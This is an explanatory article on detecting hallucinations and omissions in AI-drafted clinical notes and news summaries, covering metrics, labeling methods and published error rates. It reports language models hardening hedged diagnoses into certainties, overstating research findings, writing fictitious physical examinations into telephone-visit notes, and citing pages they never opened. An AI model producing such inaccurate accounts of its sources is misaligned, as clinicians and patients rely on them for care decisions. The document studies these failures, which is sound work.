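# Detecting hallucinations and omissions in clinical text and journalism

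## What is being checked, and against what

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now write a great deal of text meant to convey what other material contains. They turn a recorded consultation into a medical note, the records of a hospital stay into a summary, a specialist's letter into plain language, or a set of news articles into an answer. The resulting text may contain something the source material does not support, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out something it should have included, which is an omission. People look for these errors by reading and, increasingly, with software. Early work on automatically detecting unsupported content used summaries of news articles. Much of the recent work, especially on omissions, uses clinical text, while studies of chatbots' answers about the news have mainly had people classify the errors by hand.

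### One consultation, four notes

A patient tells a doctor: "My right wrist hurts since Monday. No fever. Penicillin gave me a rash as a child." The doctor answers: "It may be a sprain. Take ibuprofen 400 mg with food." That is the whole conversation. A program that drafts notes might produce any of these from it:

| Note | Text |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Right wrist pain since Monday. No fever. Rash after penicillin in childhood. Possible sprain. Ibuprofen 400 mg with food. |
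| Added finding | Right wrist pain since Monday. No fever. Rash after penicillin in childhood. Wrist tender on examination. Possible sprain. Ibuprofen 400 mg with food. |
| Altered detail | Left wrist pain since Monday. No fever. Rash after penicillin in childhood. Possible sprain. Ibuprofen 400 mg with food. |
| Omission | Right wrist pain since Monday. No fever. Possible sprain. Ibuprofen 400 mg with food. |

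The conversation is the *source*, which the note must be faithful to. A *hallucination* is content in the note that the source does not support. The tenderness is a hallucination because nobody mentioned it, and so is "left", because it replaces what the patient said. An *omission* is information in the source that the note should have included but did not. The missing penicillin reaction is an omission even though it makes no difference to today's ibuprofen, because a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic next year may have only the note to rely on.

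Products on the market make very similar errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note, on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Failures also clustered in allergy and medication information.

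Terms vary between studies. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which examines one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, calls altered content intrinsic and added content extrinsic. One system, summarizing a report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which combines a name and an office from the article in a way the article does not support. Another produced "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2025) counts inaccuracy, hallucination and omission separately, so "left wrist" would probably count as an inaccuracy and not as a hallucination.

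A source can support a statement without using the same words. Maynez and colleagues don't count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. In medicine, it is hard to decide how much may be inferred. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) accepts "metformin" where the patient named Glucophage, a brand of it, and "postprandial pain" for "pain after every meal". It even accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient who describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids. It rejects a family history of diabetes where the patient reported no family history. The researchers work for a vendor, which has an interest in a lenient standard, but the human annotators in their study arrived at a similar overall error rate. "Penicillin allergy" in the wrist note would be borderline under this standard. Many clinicians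 would write it, but the patient reported a rash and nobody in the conversation diagnosed an allergy.

### Unsupported and false

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes *faithfulness*, which is consistency with the source, from *factuality*, which is agreement with knowledge about the world. If the doctor pressed the wrist without speaking and found it tender, "Wrist tender on examination" is true but unsupported, because the recording contains no evidence of it. "Since Monday" is faithful but false if the pain began on Sunday and the patient misremembered and told the doctor Monday. According to the survey, some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, in which case the two words mean the same thing.

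It is less clear how often unsupported content is true. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the added content in their news summaries was wrong. But Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) report in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much hallucinated content agrees with world knowledge. Even in the earlier study, one system correctly dated the London election to 2016, a year the article never gives. Models with broad prior training had the highest share of true additions in that study, so the 90% figure is probably a poor guide to current systems, which are trained on far more text.

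Defining hallucination relative to the source makes checking more practical. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that a test of factuality needs an outside authority, while a test of support needs only the evidence the model was supposed to use. No database records the state of a patient's wrist on the day of the visit, so the conversation is usually all a checker has.

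### Source and reference text

Generated text can also be checked against a *reference text* instead of the source. A reference text is a note, summary or answer written by a person and used as the standard for scoring. Researchers like references because public data sets already pair consultations with clinicians' notes, and software can easily compare two notes. Once a system is in use, however, no reference exists. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reference would be the same document the model has to produce. Methods that use only the source and the generated text are called *reference-free detection*.

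References can also mislead in laboratory evaluations. If the doctor's own note reads "R wrist, ?sprain. Grip normal. Ibuprofen.", scoring the faithful note against it would count the penicillin reaction and the absence of fever as hallucinations, and the missing grip test as an omission, even though nobody mentioned the test aloud.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts of 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions with the therapists' routine notes, which contained about one word for every thirteen spoken. Five language models voted on whether the transcript supported each statement in the notes, and the majority judged 475 of 862 statements unsupported. Therapists write down how far a patient walks and how much help the patient needs, which they see or measure without saying aloud, so a program that has only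 the audio cannot recover this information.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the scribe audit, compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. More than half of all discrepancies in the first collection were facts missing from the note. Clinicians may leave facts out on purpose, so the count doesn't measure carelessness, but it is a good reason not to treat the notes as an answer key.

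### The texts that need checking

For a *consultation note*, the source is the transcript. Many such notes follow the SOAP format, with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes (objective), the assessment and the plan. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of US physicians said they use AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and the same share said they use it for chart summaries.

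A *hospital-course summary* describes an admission in the discharge papers, and its source is everything staff wrote during the stay. Lin and colleagues worked with 5,000 admissions containing 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per patient. Nearly everything in the wrist conversation belongs in the note, but a hospital summary has to leave out most of its source, so the checker must judge which sentences a competent writer would have kept.

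*Plain-language versions* start from an expert's text. In a survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 22% of doctors and 28% of nurses reported using AI to simplify medical jargon for patients. The writer of a plain-language version adds material deliberately. For example, "ibuprofen, a medicine that eases pain and swelling" is true and helps the patient, but the explanation isn't in the doctor's text, so a literal check against the source would flag it.

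For *news answers and summaries*, the source is the set of articles that the system retrieved or the user supplied. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news each week. Among those users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% want summaries and 30% want the news in an easier form. News articles contain many claims made by other people, so a faithful answer has to preserve who said what.

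### Rates, curves and agreement

Suppose a checker reads 20 notes, 10 with an error and 10 without, and flags 6 of the notes with errors and 2 of those without. Its *detection rate* is 60% and its *false-alarm rate* is 20%. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a checker that flags every note detects 100% of the errors. The frequency of errors also matters. Among 1,000 notes of which 100 contain errors, the same checker would raise 60 correct alarms and 180 false ones, and a clinician who finds that three in four alarms are false may well stop reading them. Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if the false-alarm rate is 10% or less and the detection rate exceeds it by more than chance.

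Many checkers return a score, and someone then has to choose a cut-off for flagging notes. For example, three faulty notes might score 3, 5 and 8 out of 10, and three sound notes 6, 8 and 9. Flagging notes that score 5 or below catches two faulty notes and no sound ones. Flagging those that score 8 or below catches all three faulty notes but also two sound ones. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, measures how well the scores separate faulty from sound notes, regardless of the cut-off chosen. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the share of faulty–sound pairs in which the faulty note has the lower score, counting ties as half. In this example, that is 7.5 of 9 pairs, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

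A related measure, *paired discrimination*, compares each faulty note only with its own corrected version. If the pairs in the example score 3 and 6, 5 and 8, and 8 and 9, the checker orders every pair correctly, so its paired discrimination is 1.0, although its AUC is 0.83. In practice nobody has the corrected version, so paired discrimination shows the best a checker could do rather than how it would perform on a ward.

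The labels behind all these figures come from raters, and raters disagree. Say two clinicians each mark 10 sentences out of 100 as hallucinated, and 5 of their choices coincide. They agree on 90 sentences: the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. That sounds impressive until one works out that two people marking 10 sentences each at random would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa*, in the account given by *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, is the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is taken out:

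$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two clinicians score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The score depends on how chance is defined, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions. Cohen's version calculates $P_e$ from the rate at which each rater assigns each label. If each rater were instead assumed to toss a fair coin, $P_e$ would be 0.5 and the same labels would score 0.80.

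Lin and colleagues asked two internal-medicine clinicians to judge how far a hospital summary reflected given sentences from the record. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.647 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A language model's agreement was 0.454 with one clinician and 0.414 with the other.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A reader who doubts "left wrist" can look for those words in the transcript. But "an omission leaves no text to point at", as Fox and colleagues write. The note that leaves out the penicillin reaction still reads well, and nothing in it prompts a reader to check for a missing reaction.

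Checking for omissions takes more work than checking for hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 generated notes for both. To find hallucinations, they looked for evidence in the transcript for each of 12,999 note sentences. To find omissions, they reviewed 49,590 transcript sentences, nearly four times as many, and had to decide whether each one was clinically relevant before they could count its absence from the note as an omission.

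Checking for omissions, unlike checking for hallucinations, requires first deciding what the reader needs, because a summary is not supposed to communicate all of its input, as Reiter observes in *Dont ignore omissions!*. Lin and colleagues split the task into *salience*, how much a source fact belongs in the summary, and *coverage*, whether the fact appears there in any wording. An omission is a salient fact without coverage. In the wrist note, most readers would call the penicillin reaction salient, but they could disagree about "with food". When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details without written criteria, the models agreed at a kappa of only 0.177. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.662, but for a different pair of models and a different set of details.

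When checking coverage, one matching passage is enough to show that a fact is present, but confirming that it is missing requires reading the whole note. The penicillin reaction might be recorded under allergies, in the history, or in the plan as "avoid penicillin". Fox and colleagues traced 1,791 facts through clinical notes and found 574 of them in more than one place.

Hossain and colleagues also argue that the clinician who signs the note can see a wrong statement and delete it, but must reconstruct the visit from memory to notice a missing one, which is part of the work the scribe was meant to save. This is plausible, but the human evidence is thin and does not clearly support it. In an earlier experiment with planted errors, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a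 third of each. Language models used as judges show a much wider gap between the two. One design reached an AUC of 0.811 on clinical texts with a wrong statement and 0.575 on notes with an omission.

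## How small changes of wording change the meaning

The faithful wrist note in the previous section has 19 words, and changing just one of them, "right", to "left" makes it wrong. The table groups similarly small edits by what they change. The negation example comes from *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), which tests scoring methods for spine-scan reports. The other examples are invented.

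| What changes | Source | Generated text | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Disc herniation is present. | No disc herniation is present. | The doctor looks elsewhere for the cause of the back pain. |
| Side of the body | Pain in the right wrist. | Pain in the left wrist. | A technician X-rays the wrong wrist. |
| Dose or unit | Levothyroxine 50 micrograms daily. | Levothyroxine 50 milligrams daily. | The next prescription is for a thousand times the dose. |
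| Time | Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban. | History of atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban. | A reader thinks the heart-rhythm problem is over and stops the drug that prevents strokes. |
| Certainty | Possible wrist fracture. | Wrist fracture. | The patient wears a cast over a bone that may be intact. |
| Cause | A rash appeared while she was taking amoxicillin. | Amoxicillin caused a rash. | Doctors avoid a drug that she may tolerate. |
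| Scope | Some patients improved. | Patients improved. | A doctor overestimates the chance that the next patient will. |

People make these errors too. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) reports one in ACI-Bench, a public collection of consultations with matching clinical notes. A reference note describes a tender left wrist in a patient who came in with pain in the right arm. The equivalent mistake for the spine is naming the wrong level. One of the edits by Palau and colleagues changes L4-L5 to L2-L3, which moves the problem two discs up.

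Negation is harder to check than it looks in the table. In "negative for PE or pneumonia", the word "negative" denies both pulmonary embolism (PE, a clot in the lung) and pneumonia, so a rewrite that splits the sentence has to deny each of them. "Pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" contains a negative word but means that the patient may have one. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) classes "ruled out" as certain absence and "rule out", which is only one letter different, as something that still needs testing.

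"History of" is ambiguous even among clinicians, many of whom write it for conditions the patient still has. Gupta and colleagues, who work for the scribe maker Suki AI, check separately for misuse of the phrase.

### Hedges and hardened uncertainty

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "possible" or "I think", that shows less than full commitment to a statement. Doctors often name a diagnosis before they have proof, and the hedge shows how strong the evidence is and whether more tests are needed. *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations* recorded the speech of 28 health practitioners, who used "probably" 36 times and "maybe" 12 times. Eleven used no such adverbs and relied on phrases like "could", "sort of" and "I think". The review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* lists gaze, which a transcript doesn't record, among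 the ways doctors soften a diagnosis.

Doctors hedge in writing as well. In *Hedging their Mets*, Hanauer, Liu and colleagues (2012) searched 100,000 documents from cancer patients' records and found that "may", "possible" and "likely" each appeared in more than 20,000 of them. About 98% of admission notes contained at least one phrase from the researchers' list of hedges, but the list includes words such as "several" and "positive", so the share that expressed real uncertainty is probably lower.

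Most readers would rank "likely" above "possible", but neither word has a fixed probability. Hanauer and colleagues collected earlier surveys that asked what probability "probable" stands for, and the answers varied widely, including among clinicians. The rest of the sentence also matters, since "probably pneumonia given patient history" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia", according to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025). AHRQ's *Embracing Uncertainty*, a brief from the US agency for healthcare quality, therefore favors giving numbers. Some hedges carry no information. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes real uncertainty from evasive wording that radiologists use to avoid committing themselves. A program that drafts a note cannot easily tell the two apart, so keeping the hedge is safer.

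In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues audited, the doctor says "i think you've got a little contusion", meaning a bruise, but the clinician-written reference note records a definite diagnosis. Fox and colleagues call this *hardened uncertainty*, and it was the third most common kind of discrepancy in the reference notes, after missing facts and errors. If the patient comes back still in pain, a doctor who reads "probable contusion" has more reason to look for a fracture than one who reads "contusion". The habit is older than language models. An emergency physician writes in First10EM's *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty* that putting a provisional diagnosis into the chart tends to make it final.

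Language models often state uncertain findings as definite. Du and colleagues marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents, along with the words that state how certain each one is. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarized each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient. Of the findings that the models kept, 34–46% retained their level of certainty, 38–45% became definite statements, and about 2% or fewer became more tentative. Every model did worse when writing for patients, who are least able to check the text.

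These figures may overstate the problem. More than a third of the marked findings were plain denials such as "no pneumonia", and the labels came from rules that search for listed cue words, so a denial worded differently could count as a definite statement. The direction of the error is more certain than its size. Models seem able to recognize the hedges they drop. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78% of the time.

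In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. Instead of using cue lists, they had a language-model judge compare the certainty of each pair without being told which sentence was the original. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the explanation. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. This build-up matters for hospital summaries drafted from notes that a model has already drafted. However, people agree poorly about which of two sentences is more certain (0.25, where 1 is perfect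 agreement), so many of the smaller shifts are a matter of opinion.

Spoken hedges like "I think" may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing the transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal hedges held steady or became slightly more frequent.

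Telling a model to preserve uncertainty helps. The models tested by Du and colleagues kept the right level of uncertainty more often on both tasks when instructed to keep hedged statements hedged and add no new interpretations, but the best result was only 62.5%. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a similar improvement across 4,500 patient summaries from combining instructions with retrieved explanatory material, even though the average number of uncertain claims per summary rose from 1.17 to 2.70.

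Clinicians who edit the drafts may put some hedges back. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes in 62,811 note sections. In the passages they reworded, clinicians introduced hedges in 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges in 3,135. But the reworded passages also grew by about 43%, which accounts for most of the 49% rise in the number of hedges. Direct substitutions are better evidence, but clinicians made the most common one, "likely" to "possibly", only 71 times. Even those edits may not correct errors, since clinicians in earlier interviews described phrases like "low suspicion" as legal protection.

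### Summaries that claim more than the research

A summary of a scientific study can also overstate its findings by dropping the words that limit their scope. One trial concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety, which the trial's stated conclusion did not mention.

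This example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers called a conclusion generalized if it did at least one of three things:

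- It made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such statements *generics*.
- It reported a result in the present tense. One study found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and the summary wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- It recommended an action. A study that supported the use of the Mediterranean diet became advice that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

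Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. When the models were asked simply to summarize them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, as did 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Across all the abstracts, no Claude model generalized significantly more or less often than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians. The experts generalized about as often as the articles did, but the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

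Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The instruction that worked for Du and colleagues specified what the model had to preserve, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two instructions on the same texts.

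The evidence on randomness also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more when they always chose the most probable next word, effectively the same setting. The two studies measured different things on different models, so a user can't count on this setting to solve either problem.

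These percentages measure how often the wording became broader, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The wording probably becomes broader more often than readers are misled, since many would accept the change of tense in the coffee example. Part of the cause may be how models read the original. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that lay people, scientists and two leading models interpret generics differently, and suggests that models may take an author's generic more broadly than the author meant it.

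The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. The closest later work is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one program gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A language-model judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

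The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the data set, 23–32% of conclusions from the two GPT-5.6 models scored that high, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Combining many sources is harder than summarizing one abstract, so these rates can't show whether models have improved since 2025. Some of the high scores may also be due to models not reading their sources, since one of the GPT-5.6 models opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Still, the results are good evidence that the problem persists in current systems. They don't support choosing a model by its maker, because Claude did best in the earlier study and the GPT models did best in this one.

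### The same words in a different section

Moving words to a different section of a document can also change their meaning. In the subjective section of a SOAP note, "wrist tender" means the patient says the wrist hurts to touch, while in the objective section it means the doctor pressed the wrist and found it tender.

This happened in the telephone consultations described earlier, whose notes recorded physical examinations. Fox and colleagues describe the error as history rewritten as examination, because the notes presented what the patient had reported as something the clinician had observed. A checker that only searches the transcript for mention of a rash would pass such a note, because the patient did mention one. But the next doctor will give an observed rash more weight than a reported one, and the clinician who signs the note vouches for an examination that never took place.

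Misplaced content is also a common complaint, made by 10% of the 480 users of Suki's scribe who left unfavorable comments over a year. To make the complaint checkable, Gupta and colleagues split it into separate questions. Content in the wrong section is *leakage*. If the right section also contains it, it is a duplicate too, and if not, the right section has an omission. The direction of the move matters because each section has its own rules. For example, a quotation from the patient belongs in the history, but a definitive diagnosis doesn't.

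Splitting a broad question into narrower ones reduced false alarms. Researchers planted misplaced sentences in 40 reference notes and asked a model one broad question about misplacement. The model found every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes, so its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.30. Asking about one pair of sections at a time raised this difference to 0.72. Part of the gain came from more carefully written prompts. When the prompts for both versions were written with equal effort, the gain was 0.19–0.26.

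Real misplacements were much harder to find. In notes from actual use, only 24% of the checker's flags matched misplacements that clinicians had marked, and it found 13% of the marked misplacements. Clinicians often object to subtler things than a sentence in the wrong place, such as a plan they think belongs in the assessment.

### Different words with the same meaning

Two notes can also look very different and agree on everything that matters. A doctor in a hurry might write the wrist note like this:

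> ?Sprain R wrist, painful since Mon. Denies fever. PCN: rash as a child. Rx ibuprofen 0.4 g w/ food.

The order has changed, PCN stands for penicillin, and the dose is in grams, but a clinician would learn the same things from it. Software often handles this kind of shorthand poorly. The medical dictionary that Du and colleagues used frequently had no match for abbreviations such as PNA (pneumonia). Under their classification, even the question mark would count as a change of meaning, because "?" and "possible" are at different levels of certainty, although many doctors use them interchangeably.

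Some apparent synonyms change the meaning. If the doctor had written "afebrile" instead of "denies fever", some readers would assume that someone had taken the patient's temperature. Specialists can also disagree about which changes are errors. Palau and colleagues treat the change from "disc bulge" to "disc protrusion" as a harmless paraphrase and the change from "disc herniation" to "disc bulge" as an error. Radiologists usually class a protrusion as a type of herniation, which would make both changes errors. Palau and colleagues also count replacing "stenosis" with "narrowing" as an error, although stenosis means narrowing. The other edits they consider harmless, repeating sentences and adding a standard header, are less open to dispute.

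An error detector therefore has to flag small edits that change the meaning and ignore large ones that don't. It should flag the note that says "left", which differs from the faithful note by one word, and pass the abbreviated note, which differs in most of its words. Missing the first kind of edit lowers the detection rate, and flagging the second raises the false-alarm rate, so a fair test needs both.

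## How people label the errors, and why published rates differ

To test an error detector, people first have to label the errors in a set of texts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some systems do hallucinate more than others, but the rates also depend on what labelers count as an error, how strictly they read, and whether they accept conclusions the source doesn't state.

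### Labeling sentence by sentence

The 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues, who worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-drafting product. They ran 18 experiments, nearly all with GPT-4, changing the prompt or the note-writing steps each time. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, mostly between real doctors and actors playing patients.

After passing a test on the method, fifty doctors labeled the notes for £5 a note. Two of them reviewed each note, checking every sentence of the note against the transcript for hallucinations and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. When the two doctors disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided. The article doesn't report how often they disagreed.

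The researchers sorted the 191 hallucinations into four types. The examples here are invented and use the wrist consultation.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Content with no evidence in the transcript | Wrist tender on examination. | 82 |
| Negation | Denial of a clinically relevant fact | No previous drug reactions. | 56 |
| Contextual | A mixture of unrelated topics | Rash on right wrist after penicillin. | 33 |
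| Causality | A guess at the cause of a condition | Sprain due to a fall. | 20 |

The team sorted omissions by content: the current problem, the patient's background (which includes allergies, so the penicillin reaction would go here), or the explanation and plan. They labeled an error of either kind *major* if it could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and otherwise *minor*. For major errors, they also combined the likelihood of the error with the worst harm it might do, on a scale from a minor injury to the deaths of several patients. Makers of medical devices assess risk in a similar way.

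The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Comparing these percentages directly is misleading because they have different denominators. The average transcript had about 110 sentences, many of which don't belong in a note, while the average note had about 29. Each note had an average of 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. Omissions were therefore nine times as common per note, though their percentage is only just over twice as high.

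The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a clinician who opens one is more likely to be missing something important than to read something dangerous that nobody said. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more often major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but there were far more omissions overall.

The 1.47% is also an average over very different ways of writing a note. One experiment, in which GPT-4 listed the facts before it wrote, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total, while another produced three. The experiments include a set of notes by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions. The best results probably overstate the software's accuracy, because the team revised its prompts and retested them on the same small set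 of consultations.

### From sentences to whole notes

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of 100 emergency-department summaries and omissions in 47%. Only a third of the summaries had no errors. Their study and the one by Asgari and colleagues both used the June 2023 release of GPT-4, so the age of the model can't explain why Asgari's hallucination rate was 1.47% and theirs was 42%.

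The unit of counting explains much of it. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because errors cluster in bad notes. Fox and colleagues estimate that their audit of three commercial scribes found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. Scattered at random, that many errors would reach about 37% of the notes, but they reached only 31%.

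By the same calculation, if 3.45% of transcript sentences are omitted, 98% of notes contain an omission, about twice the 47% that Williams, Kornblith and colleagues reported. Counting only major omissions also gives 47%. The exact match is a coincidence, but their reviewers may well have ignored the small losses that Asgari's doctors labeled minor.

The source text also differed, since GPT-4 was condensing an emergency doctor's written note of about 800 words rather than a conversation. The reviewers counted a mistake as an inaccuracy, not a hallucination, if the correct value was in the source. Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of summaries, so counting them as hallucinations would put the share of summaries with hallucinations between 42% and 52%.

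The source notes also had gaps, because the hospital had removed details that might identify patients. GPT-4 filled 15 of these gaps with guesses such as "headache", and those guesses made up almost a third of the 48 hallucinations. Without them, the share of summaries with a hallucination could be as low as 27%. But one of the guesses attributed a migraine patient's symptoms to a probable stroke, and the reviewing physician scored it as the most harmful error of all. Recordings can also have gaps. In the scribe audit, when a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, lowers the audit's overall rate from 31.3% of notes to 24.8%.

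Doctors who use the summaries at work report different rates. During a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital, software emailed drafts overnight to the doctors in charge, who could use, edit or ignore them, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The doctors reported omissions in 25% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to the trade publisher TechTarget. Better models probably explain part of the fall from 42%. A doctor with patients waiting is also likely to read less closely than a researcher, and some of the "inaccuracies" might count as hallucinations elsewhere.

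Studies that use the same error categories can still get different results. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026), from a Japanese hospital, uses the categories of Asgari and colleagues but reports 19 hallucinations and one omission, whereas they found more omissions than hallucinations.

### How strictly reviewers read

Fox and colleagues measured how much an error rate can change with the strictness of the judging alone. In their audit, Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one particular kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each one, with instructions to reject it if the note was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements.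 This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 review the proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, with a more lenient instruction to accept any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9% to 79%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% under the original procedure to 97%. The rate also depended on the model, as Claude alone found errors in 28% of the notes under the strict instruction and GPT-5.5 alone found them in 55%.

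Nobody can say which of these rates is correct, but 31.3% is probably low by a clinician's standard. Two clinicians judged a mix of accepted and rejected errors without knowing which were which. They considered 32 of the 33 accepted errors genuine, and all 13 of the rejected ones. Those 13 came from a group that the models had rated highly important.

Strictness also changes which kinds of error a study finds. The two models and their tiebreaker accepted 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, 25% of the fabrications and only 6% of the omissions. Omissions take more judgment to confirm than wrong doses, which are easy to check against the transcript. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions a second time and found that 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician might still count an allergy as omitted if it is missing from the "Allergies"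 section.

This helps explain why omissions made up 23% of errors in the audit but 54–86% in three earlier audits by human reviewers. Differences between products also contribute. In one of those earlier audits, the same reviewers found that omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. Results look more alike when studies count the same thing. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 notes that a scribe had drafted for them and reported omissions in 18%.

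### Whether an inference is a hallucination

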